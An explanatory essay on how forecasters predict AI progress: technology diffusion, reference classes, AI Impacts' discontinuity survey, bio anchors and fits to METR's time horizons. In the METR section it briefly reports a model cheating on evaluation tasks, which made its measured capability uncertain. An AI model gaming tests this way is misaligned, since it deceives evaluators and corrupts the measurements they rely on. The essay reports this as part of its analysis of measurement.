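If coding is 36% of the work, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The calculation treats more coding activity as faster coding, which is only roughly right, and it uses the highest of the economists' figures, 180%. But it shows how large gains in one task can produce only modest gains in the finished product. To raise releases further, a firm has to change the other 64% of the work, which includes reviewing code, testing it and deciding what to build.

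### Could AI spread faster than the motor did?

A factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electricity in 1910 often had to give up a building that was still usable. By contrast, firms can use language models over the internet on computers they already own, which helps explain why so many people started using them so soon.

But replacing a steam engine with a motor was also the easy part of electrification. A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps its hourly billing, procedures and division of work has done something similar. Its old procedures still work, so the partners may see little reason to replace them.

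AI needs new buildings, but mostly its suppliers, rather than its users, have to put them up. Carollo and colleagues describe a surge of investment in data centres that has pushed up the price of memory chips. Factories switched to buying electricity from suppliers only gradually. According to Atack and Bateman, they generated 64% of the power for their motors themselves in 1909, but by 1929 they bought 64% of it. Most AI users have bought AI from large suppliers from the start, so they can skip the stage of producing their own.

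AI may also do some of the reorganising. Electric motors could not redesign factories, but a language model can write the software for a new procedure, update the manuals and answer employees' questions. If models become good at planning such changes, they will shorten the delay, and AI will spread faster than the normal-technology forecast predicts. In late 2026 models were still weak at this kind of open-ended judgement. Some delays do not depend on planning. A drug trial has to continue until doctors can see whether the patients get better, and somebody has to take responsibility if a new procedure goes wrong.

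New companies may do more to spread AI than better plans at existing ones. A firm that starts with AI has no old procedures to replace, just as a new factory in the 1920s had no line shafts to remove. It can take customers from older firms that are slow to change, so an industry can be transformed even if most of its existing firms never reorganise.

Slow adoption is not evidence that the models will improve slowly. Power stations became much more efficient between 1910 and 1920, while factory productivity grew more slowly than before. AI developers can likewise use their models for research long before a typical hospital adopts them.

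The argument for slow diffusion doesn't cover misuse either. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker can do harm without first changing an organisation. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI unusually dangerous because new abilities can surprise even its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan think the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and that governments should invest in stronger defences throughout society. The speed at which offices adopted electricity doesn't help predict which side will benefit more.

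### Normal technologies can do great harm

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that is right, the essay could still be correct. One can make a stronger criticism by accepting the comparison with earlier technologies and examining how their arrival affected people at the time.

Farming eventually fed far more people, but skeletons suggest that many early farmers were less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. In Britain, wages stagnated for about half a century, longer than most working lives, while industry advanced. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this period, known as Engels' Pause, as an example of delayed benefits. Many workers who moved to the new factory towns also died early from diseases that spread in crowded, dirty streets.

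Other technologies helped people almost at once. Vaccines and clean water are the clearest cases. Industrial wages also rose sharply in the United States as factories electrified, though the end of mass immigration was an important cause. The early effects of a technology depend heavily on who gains power from it and how governments respond. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's harms to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. Slow diffusion would give governments more time to deal with these harms but could also prolong a painful transition.

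### Doubts about the category

Some economists question whether "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. In 2008 the economic historian Alexander Field asked whether economic history needed it at all. The category's boundaries are vague. A list by the economist Richard Lipsey and colleagues runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and includes ways of organising work, such as mass production. Discussing this list, David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", because history may be too short for so many separate revolutions.

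Hindsight is a more serious problem for forecasters. Economists put steam and electricity on the list of general-purpose technologies after both had transformed the economy. Nuclear power looked like a good candidate in the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected it to drive ships, aircraft and cars, but it became one of several ways to generate electricity. Because economists rarely list technologies that disappoint, forecasters can't use the list to estimate how likely a promising new one is to succeed.

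The list is not much better at predicting how long success takes. Steam needed about a century to have its largest effect, and electricity about forty years. Computers took perhaps 25, counting from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971 to the rise in American productivity growth in the late 1990s. These figures suggest that the delay is getting shorter, but each depends on the starting date. Electricity was as slow as steam if we count from 1821, when Michael Faraday built a simple electric motor. Forecasts for AI would likewise differ by decades depending on whether they counted from ChatGPT in 2022 or the first neural networks in the 1950s.

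## Can past technologies supply a base rate for AI?

A forecaster has only three delays to learn from, those of steam, electricity and computers, and each depends on a disputed starting date. To get more cases, a forecaster could choose a reference class of similar technologies, count how often the outcome occurred, and adjust for anything unusual about AI. Psychologists call this the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which starts from the details of the case itself, such as how language models learn.

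The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* illustrates the difference with a team designing a school curriculum. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on such a team in Israel in the 1970s, and it expected to finish in two and a half years at most. Then a colleague who knew of similar teams recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish.

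In 1979 Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a way to combine the two views:

Forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

- **Class average** is the average outcome among the similar cases.
- **Own estimate** is what the forecaster would have predicted from the details alone.
- **r** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely such estimates have tracked real outcomes before.

If similar teams took eight years on average, a team expects to take two, and r is 0.2, the forecast is 6.8 years.

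The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg made this a routine method in construction. His 2004 guidance for the British government compared the budgets of past railways with their final costs. Planners of a new railway had to add 40% to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. For a planned tram line in Edinburgh, the larger addition raised the estimate from £255 million to £400 million.

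Planners can use a base rate for railways because they have the budget and final cost of dozens of them, all in the same units. Nobody has comparable records for technologies like AI, and people disagree about which technologies are like AI.

### Ninety suggestions and ten large jumps

AI Impacts looked for past cases of sudden progress by asking for candidates on Facebook and Quora, searching for steep graphs online, and offering $50 to $500 for a strong example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. It collected about ninety suggestions. Researchers then looked for related quantities with usable historical records, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day.

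AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by the years of progress it would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. In its example, a quantity growing by 2 units a year stands at 600, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of earlier progress, so the discontinuity is 100 years minus the five that passed, or 95 years.

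*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises results for 38 trends. Ten events each produced more than a century of progress at once, measured against a clear earlier trend. They are the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, a German gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor. Five more produced clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 departed from a trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too patchy for the departures to mean much. Penicillin and the printing press caused no clear jump in anything the researchers measured.

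Some of the jumps came from technologies that had been improving steadily. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were four times as fast as the liners. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because aeroplanes had gained the range to make the trip. Grace thinks somebody watching rockets could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way.

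AI could produce a similar jump if its reliability rises steadily until it passes the level employers require for unsupervised work. People could anticipate the jump by measuring reliability, but not by counting only finished work.

The count of ten also depends on judgements about the earlier trends. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if all ships followed that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

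A more serious problem is how AI Impacts found its cases. People who want a reward for examples of sudden progress won't send in examples of slow progress, and AI Impacts expects its collection to be "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. Its aim was to learn how easy such jumps are to find and when they happen, not to measure how common they are. Missing data could hide some jumps, but probably not enough to cancel the bias. Four of the ten events also came from three trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

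### One survey, two base rates

Suppose a forecaster is confident that AI will overtake the best human researchers within ten years, and wants to know the chance of a large jump in that time. They could use at least two reference classes from the survey.

One is the class of all years. In an average trend, the chance of a large, clear jump was about 0.1% a year. If the next ten years are like the years in the survey:

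Chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 1%

The other class is all progress. In an average trend, 14% of the progress came in large, clear jumps. If the progress that takes AI past the best researchers is like the progress in the survey, it has a 14% chance of being part of such a jump.

| Reference class | Rate in the survey | Chance of a large jump within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.1% a year | 1% |
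| Progress | 14% of all progress | At least 14% |

Both answers use the same data, but one is at least fourteen times the other. They differ because large jumps are rare but each contains a lot of progress. Counting by years also gives weight to long periods when little happened, such as the seven thousand years in which the tallest structures grew from 5 metres to 13. AI is changing quickly, which is a reason to count by progress, though someone who expects the next decade to be ordinary has a reason to count by years.

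Narrower classes give different base rates. If jumps from unclear trends are included, features of products, such as the size of a ship or a gun's rate of fire, averaged two large jumps per trend, and everything else averaged 0.3. A forecaster could argue for putting AI test scores in either class, since a score is a feature of a product but also measures how well the product serves its purpose. The survey included two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a substantial jump. This is weak evidence of smooth progress in AI, because about 32% of all the trends had a large, clear jump, so two trends picked at random would both lack one 46% of the time.

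The survey's definition of a large jump also fits AI badly, because a fast-moving field needs an enormous gain to get a century ahead. METR's time horizon is doubling every four months, so even ten years of progress at that rate would multiply it about a billion times, taking a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of more than 100,000 years. A far smaller jump could transform the economy and still not count as a discontinuity. For AI, a more useful base rate would be how often a technology improved tenfold within a year, whatever its earlier pace.

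### Do language models follow the usual pattern?

Past technologies may be more useful for predicting the order of events. Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the survey, describes four regularities in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) and gives about even odds that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

First versions usually have little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed within weeks. Early language models fit this pattern well. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could write a few plausible paragraphs before becoming incoherent, and Willison found the first release of Claude Code too unreliable for daily work. ChatGPT was popular immediately, but many language models came before it. The pattern is hard to refute because a defender can usually find an earlier, worse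 version and call it the first.

The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception. Its designers had to produce a usable weapon quickly and in secret, from very scarce material, so they solved the practical problems before testing anything. He warns that a government project costing billions could likewise produce an AI system that is dangerous in its first version. AI companies also spend billions, but they have mostly had commercial reasons to release weak versions early.

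Progress often speeds up after a breakthrough. The brightness of the most intense artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960. Similarly, Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change of pace coincided with a jump. METR's time horizon began to double faster around 2024, when developers started training models to reason by trial and error. Korzekwa's main counterexample is computer hardware, which improved smoothly through several changes of technology. This exception matters for AI, which runs on the same hardware.

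Major advances also tend to follow a run of less famous ones. ChatGPT followed AlexNet, a program that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, and the transformer, the network design behind most language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. ChatGPT's fit with this pattern is weak evidence because, as Korzekwa concedes, every advance follows a period of record progress when progress is accelerating.

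Finally, experts often disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work. Manhattan Project scientists made widely varying estimates of the bomb's power, and some expected it to fail. For AI, the best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of 277 experts in August and September 2025. It asked when AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. One specialist thought that current AI could not do creative mathematics at all. Little more than a year later, as Understanding AI reported in November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

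If these patterns hold, a poor first attempt is a bad reason to dismiss a new ability. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, the best achieved 15% of the human method's gain. That may have been a poor first attempt at something that will later work, like the first telegraph cable, or it may have been just a failure. A forecaster can't use the patterns to tell which, because they describe breakthroughs already known to have succeeded.

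### Reference class tennis

Two people who both prefer the outside view can still disagree completely. One argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so its effects will take decades. The other replies that AI is a new kind of intelligence, and that the last new kind, humans, took over the planet. The first objects that one case is too few to supply a base rate, so the second adds farming and industry, each of which greatly sped up economic growth. People who argue about forecasting call this reference class tennis. Each side picks a class that gives the answer it already favoured, and there is no rule for settling which class to use.

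The Forecasting Research Institute found the same disagreement when it asked experts how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On average, they gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level of the rise of humans.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people should stop saying “outside view” and name the method they mean. He lists several uses of the phrase, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and simply finding a claim too weird to believe. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, so weaker methods benefit from that method's good reputation. One reviewer objected that misuse is no reason to give up a useful term, and that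 asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Either approach exposes some bad arguments, but two people who both name a reference class can still disagree about which one to use.

Another remedy is to set a stricter standard for reference classes. Kokotajlo adds, following Yudkowsky, that a reference class should contain many cases that closely resemble the new one, and that anything less is only an analogy. Railways meet this standard, but no class proposed for AI comes close.

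A forecaster can also average several classes. Weighting the 1% and the 14% from AI Impacts' survey equally gives 7.5%. The two players would then argue about the weights, but neither could ignore the other's class.

The most practical remedy is to have some people choose the cases and someone else make the forecast. Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong devised a procedure for this called structured analogies. Experts list past cases, rate how similar each is to the new one, and match each past case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new one. An administrator then works out the forecast from their answers.

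The procedure still depends on how the forecaster describes the new case. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, finds the general approach appealing but the execution badly flawed. The word "alarm" is one reason for doubt, because people tend to use it for warnings that proved false and to remember accurate warnings as good advice. Asking experts for past cases of technology "hype" would create the same problem for AI.

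### How accurate have these methods been?

Structured analogies did better than unaided judgement in a test on eight real conflicts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict what decisions people had made in each conflict:

| Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Experts without a procedure | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

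Unaided experts did little better than chance, and working together did not help those who used analogies. The 60% figure may partly reflect the experts in that group, since people who could recall two relevant cases and had lived through one might have predicted better with any method. Nobody forecasting AI has direct experience of electrification or the Manhattan Project, so the 46% figure is the fairer comparison. However, it comes from forecasts of decisions in conflicts and may not apply to forecasts of a technology's pace.

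Forecasts about AI itself have a worse record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

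| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four. These errors are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones, because faster progress in language models would raise every score at once. The mistake was still large, and it was larger for the superforecasters, who have the best general record.

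The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some other technologies. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as they did. The assumption that new technologies always disappoint would therefore have been right for hydrogen but wrong for AI.

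Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

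### A base rate for famous problems

Even a sensible base rate depends on the period chosen, as the Millennium Prize question shows. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced its prizes for seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians solved one in the next 25 years. That is about 4% a year, or 18% over five years. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland puts the problems' average age at roughly a hundred years. One solution in a century is 1% a year, or 5% over five years.

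The median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2030, close to the higher figure. Mayland gave 40%, relying mainly on an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from a solution. The question stays open until 2030, but since Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Mayland's forecast looks better than the median. The base rate measured how fast people solve these problems without AI, so it left out the effect the experts were asked to forecast.

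The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution for its prize, so the Riemann proof, released in November 2026, cannot count before late 2028. The institute took about seven years to recognise the one earlier solution, and a similar wait would delay recognition of the Riemann proof past 2030. Mayland noticed the two-year rule and put the chance by 2027 at 2%. That forecast will almost certainly score well, however much AI contributed to the proof. A forecaster's good score on such a question may therefore reflect careful reading of the rules rather than insight into AI.

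### What the panel expected in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the institute's experts still gave distant dates. The institute asked when most of them would agree that AI outperformed a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Superforecasters put the 50% date at 2047.

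The experts' short-term forecasts again looked too cautious. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that AI completed with 80% success would take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) likewise describes software forecasts from 14 January that felt "much too conservative" to the forecaster a month later.

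These misses are only a weak reason to suspect that 2050 is too late. The milestone covers every occupation, including many whose work cannot be checked automatically, and it sets a limit on cost. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so the forecasters who best predicted AI test results would not settle the question either.

### Reasoning from the brain

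The best-known long-range forecast of AI, called "bio anchors", used comparisons with biology instead. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person, and when developers would be able to afford it. One of her estimates, or anchors, started from the computation that a human brain performs. Another used all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

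She then estimated how fast effective computation was growing, meaning the computation used in training multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. The rest is simple:

Years to wait = log(required ÷ available) / log(yearly growth)

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander argues that this was about twenty years too late, mostly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient every year, but the real figure was about 3. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

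A simplified version of the calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose that the requirement was a trillion times what developers had in 2020, and that growth is steady:

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| With only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| With every input corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

This correction alone accounts for nine of the ten years between the first and last rows. Cotra's own dates were later than these because her model was more complicated.

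The mistake came from a poor choice of reference class. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for AI overall, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test. But later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet, a 2012 program, was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

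*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* criticizes the whole method. It argues that rough estimates work when each guess is off by a factor of two or so. Five such guesses multiplied together will typically be off by a factor of less than five, because some errors cancel, but one guess with no connection to reality ruins the result. More than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor came from tiny worms called nematodes, and the paper argues that using worms as evidence about AI should make people suspicious of the method's other estimates too. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancelled out, and that using only the most plausible one, the human brain, barely changes the answer.

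Alexander is more convincing about the error in the growth rate, because others have measured that rate and the arithmetic is easy to check. The critics are right that nobody has tested the anchors. When the analyst John Crox put corrected figures into a later version of the model, it gave 2030. That matches what many people in AI now expect, but the match doesn't confirm the forecast. The institute's experts, who were asked about a somewhat different milestone, gave a median of 2050, close to Cotra's original answer. If they are right, Cotra may have set the requirement too low as well as the growth rate, so that the two errors partly cancelled out.

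Some later forecasters have kept Cotra's focus on computation but dropped the comparisons with biology. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computation an AI system would need to replace a company's programmers, so its evidence comes from language models.

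## Can the curve of past progress show what comes next?

Forecasters who distrust comparisons with brains, bombs and factories can instead extrapolate from AI's own record, most often METR's time horizon. But they have to choose a type of curve, and several usually fit the data. People tend to choose by analogy with something else that grew. An exponential curve reminds them of computer chips, which improved by a steady percentage for decades, and a sigmoid reminds them of an epidemic, which slows down when it runs out of people to infect.

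### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then tries every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

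- **p** is the chance that the model completes a task.
- **t** is how long the task takes a person.
- **h** is the model's time horizon.
- **β** (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, p is 50% whatever β is. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human working time, and models usually finish much faster than people do. A model's 50% success rate at its horizon is an average across tasks, and its odds on individual tasks vary. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires don't know the project they are working on, so a two-hour task is closer to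 two hours of a new freelancer's time than of an experienced employee's.

### From two hours to a working week

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 (METR's update) | About a working week |

The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. In March 2025, METR had estimated seven months for the period since 2019. The shorter doubling time raises annual growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold. *METR Time Horizons* describes the same change, with annual growth rising from about threefold before 2024 to about tenfold.

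The figures for single models are much less certain than the trend. Aigazine gives a range of just under 2 hours to over 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The ranges are wide mainly because there are too few long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, but it still had few tasks that the newest models failed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only 5 tasks out of 228 that take a person 16 hours or more. In May, METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks.

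Cheating makes the problem worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for such errors and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task really takes people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error grew with task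 length. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

Every sigmoid starts out close to an exponential. The exact relation is:

S = E × (1 − S / K)

- **S** is the value on the sigmoid.
- **E** is the value on the exponential that the sigmoid follows at the start.
- **K** is the sigmoid's ceiling.

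The gap between the exponential and the sigmoid, as a fraction of the exponential, therefore exactly equals the share of the ceiling that the sigmoid has reached. As a fraction of the sigmoid, the gap is slightly larger. The last column assumes that the exponential doubles every four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the exponential is above the sigmoid | Time until the sigmoid is halfway up |
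|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 27 months |
| 10% | 11% | 13 months |
| 25% | 33% | 6 months |
| 50% | 100% | |

A forecaster who wants a year's warning has to notice a gap of about 11%. The top of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than ten times the bottom. If every model's measurement were that uncertain and the errors were independent, the forecaster would need about 125 models at the same point on the curve to tell an 11% gap from chance. The real number may be smaller, because part of the error comes from the tasks, which all the models share. But METR has tested only a few dozen models, spread over seven years. The forecaster also has to estimate the exponential from the same data, and a slightly flatter exponential can fit data with a small bend.

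Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours. It might level off at 400 hours or at 4,000 hours (about two working years), or it might have no ceiling.

| | Ceiling of 400 hours | Ceiling of 4,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 5.5 hours | 5.0 hours | 5.0 hours |
| Now | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| In one year | 188 hours | 299 hours | 320 hours |
| In two years | 351 hours | 1,570 hours | 2,560 hours |
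| In three years | 393 hours | 3,350 hours | 20,480 hours |

A year ago the three curves differed by half an hour, so nobody could have told them apart. In three years the highest will be about fifty times the lowest. METR gives the same reason for not fitting a sigmoid to its own data. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and with data from only the left-hand side of the curve, small differences produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

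### A turning point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve reaches its turning point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, on 6 June 2025. That is eight months before the paper appeared in February 2026.

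A sigmoid's turning point, where its growth starts to slow, is at exactly half its ceiling. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the supposed turning point, so a sigmoid that passed close to GPT-5's score of 2 hours 17 minutes would level off at no more than about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that limit in a score METR published in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper, but the paper's data stopped one model earlier. Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours, and GPT-6 Astra about a working week.

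Ge and colleagues' fitting method helps to explain the result. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so missing a three-hour horizon by 10% counted 3,600 times as much as missing a three-minute horizon by 10%, and the last few models largely determined the curve. METR uses the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. On Ge and colleagues' measure, the average squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but they concede that the comparison is unfair because METR didn't fit its curve to that measure.

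Their second model treats a language model's ability as the product of two things, the base model and the reasoning that later training adds, each following its own sigmoid. They proved that a product of several sigmoids, spaced out in time, can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress in late 2024, just as improvement in base models was slowing, and progress would level off without another breakthrough of the same size. They put reasoning's turning point at 6 June 2026.

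This forecast stayed close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026, then diverged from it. By November the measured horizon was well above both. Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, about half of what GPT-6 Astra achieved. The exponential that Ge and colleagues criticized was also wrong, because it was too slow. Cotra's January forecast allowed for faster progress, with a median of 24 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40, but it was still somewhat low.

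Ge and colleagues said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and wanted only "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". They called continued exponential growth plausible, but their conclusion goes further and describes progress as "plateauing or possibly linear". Results from later models have refuted that description, though Ge and colleagues are still right that the exponential forecasts are fragile. The same record supported both a plateau at under five hours and a doubling every seven months, and both forecasts were wrong within a year.

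### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, makes the point about fragility more carefully. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and narrows it using the data. The reanalysis borrows a method from exam scoring that gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon measured in hours.

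All four shapes fitted the past about equally well. They gave these dates for reaching a horizon of one month and one of 125 years, a figure connected with the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated programming:

| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years | 95% range for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic (speeding up) | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
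| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never | |

In the first row, going from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings. At this model's estimate of 4.3 months per doubling, that takes just under four years.

Any one row's 95% range is misleading on its own. The straight-line model gives a range of 2031 to 2033, but this assumes that growth is a straight line, which the data don't settle. According to the post, "Your priors rule here" when choosing between the shapes, meaning that the choice depends on what a forecaster believed before looking at the data. Someone who thinks of AI as another kind of computer chip will choose the straight line, while someone who expects AI to speed up its own development will choose a curve that bends upwards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating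 AI research right now*, notes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

METR staff replied in the comments that their data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes would fit the early years badly. The author then refitted all four shapes to the full data. They still fitted about equally well, but the early language models created a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve followed closely.

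The staff also disputed the claim that METR overstates the horizon at 80% success about tenfold. The claim assumed that METR describes a task of average difficulty for its length and ignores the unusually hard ones. The author accepted that this misdescribed METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as the published ones. The statistician worried more about the longest tasks, because people had been timed on only about 5 of the 30 longest and the times for the rest were estimates.

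### The choice of units

Whether progress counts as exponential also depends on the units. If a model's time horizon goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight, it grows exponentially in hours but linearly in doublings. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warmth. Without such a scale, "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI is hitting a wall" can both describe a test rather than AI's capability. The time horizon has the same weakness, since Fithian found that equal multiples of it are not equally hard to achieve.

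A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting only the horizon, but few people care about the horizon for its own sake, and it is only loosely related to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

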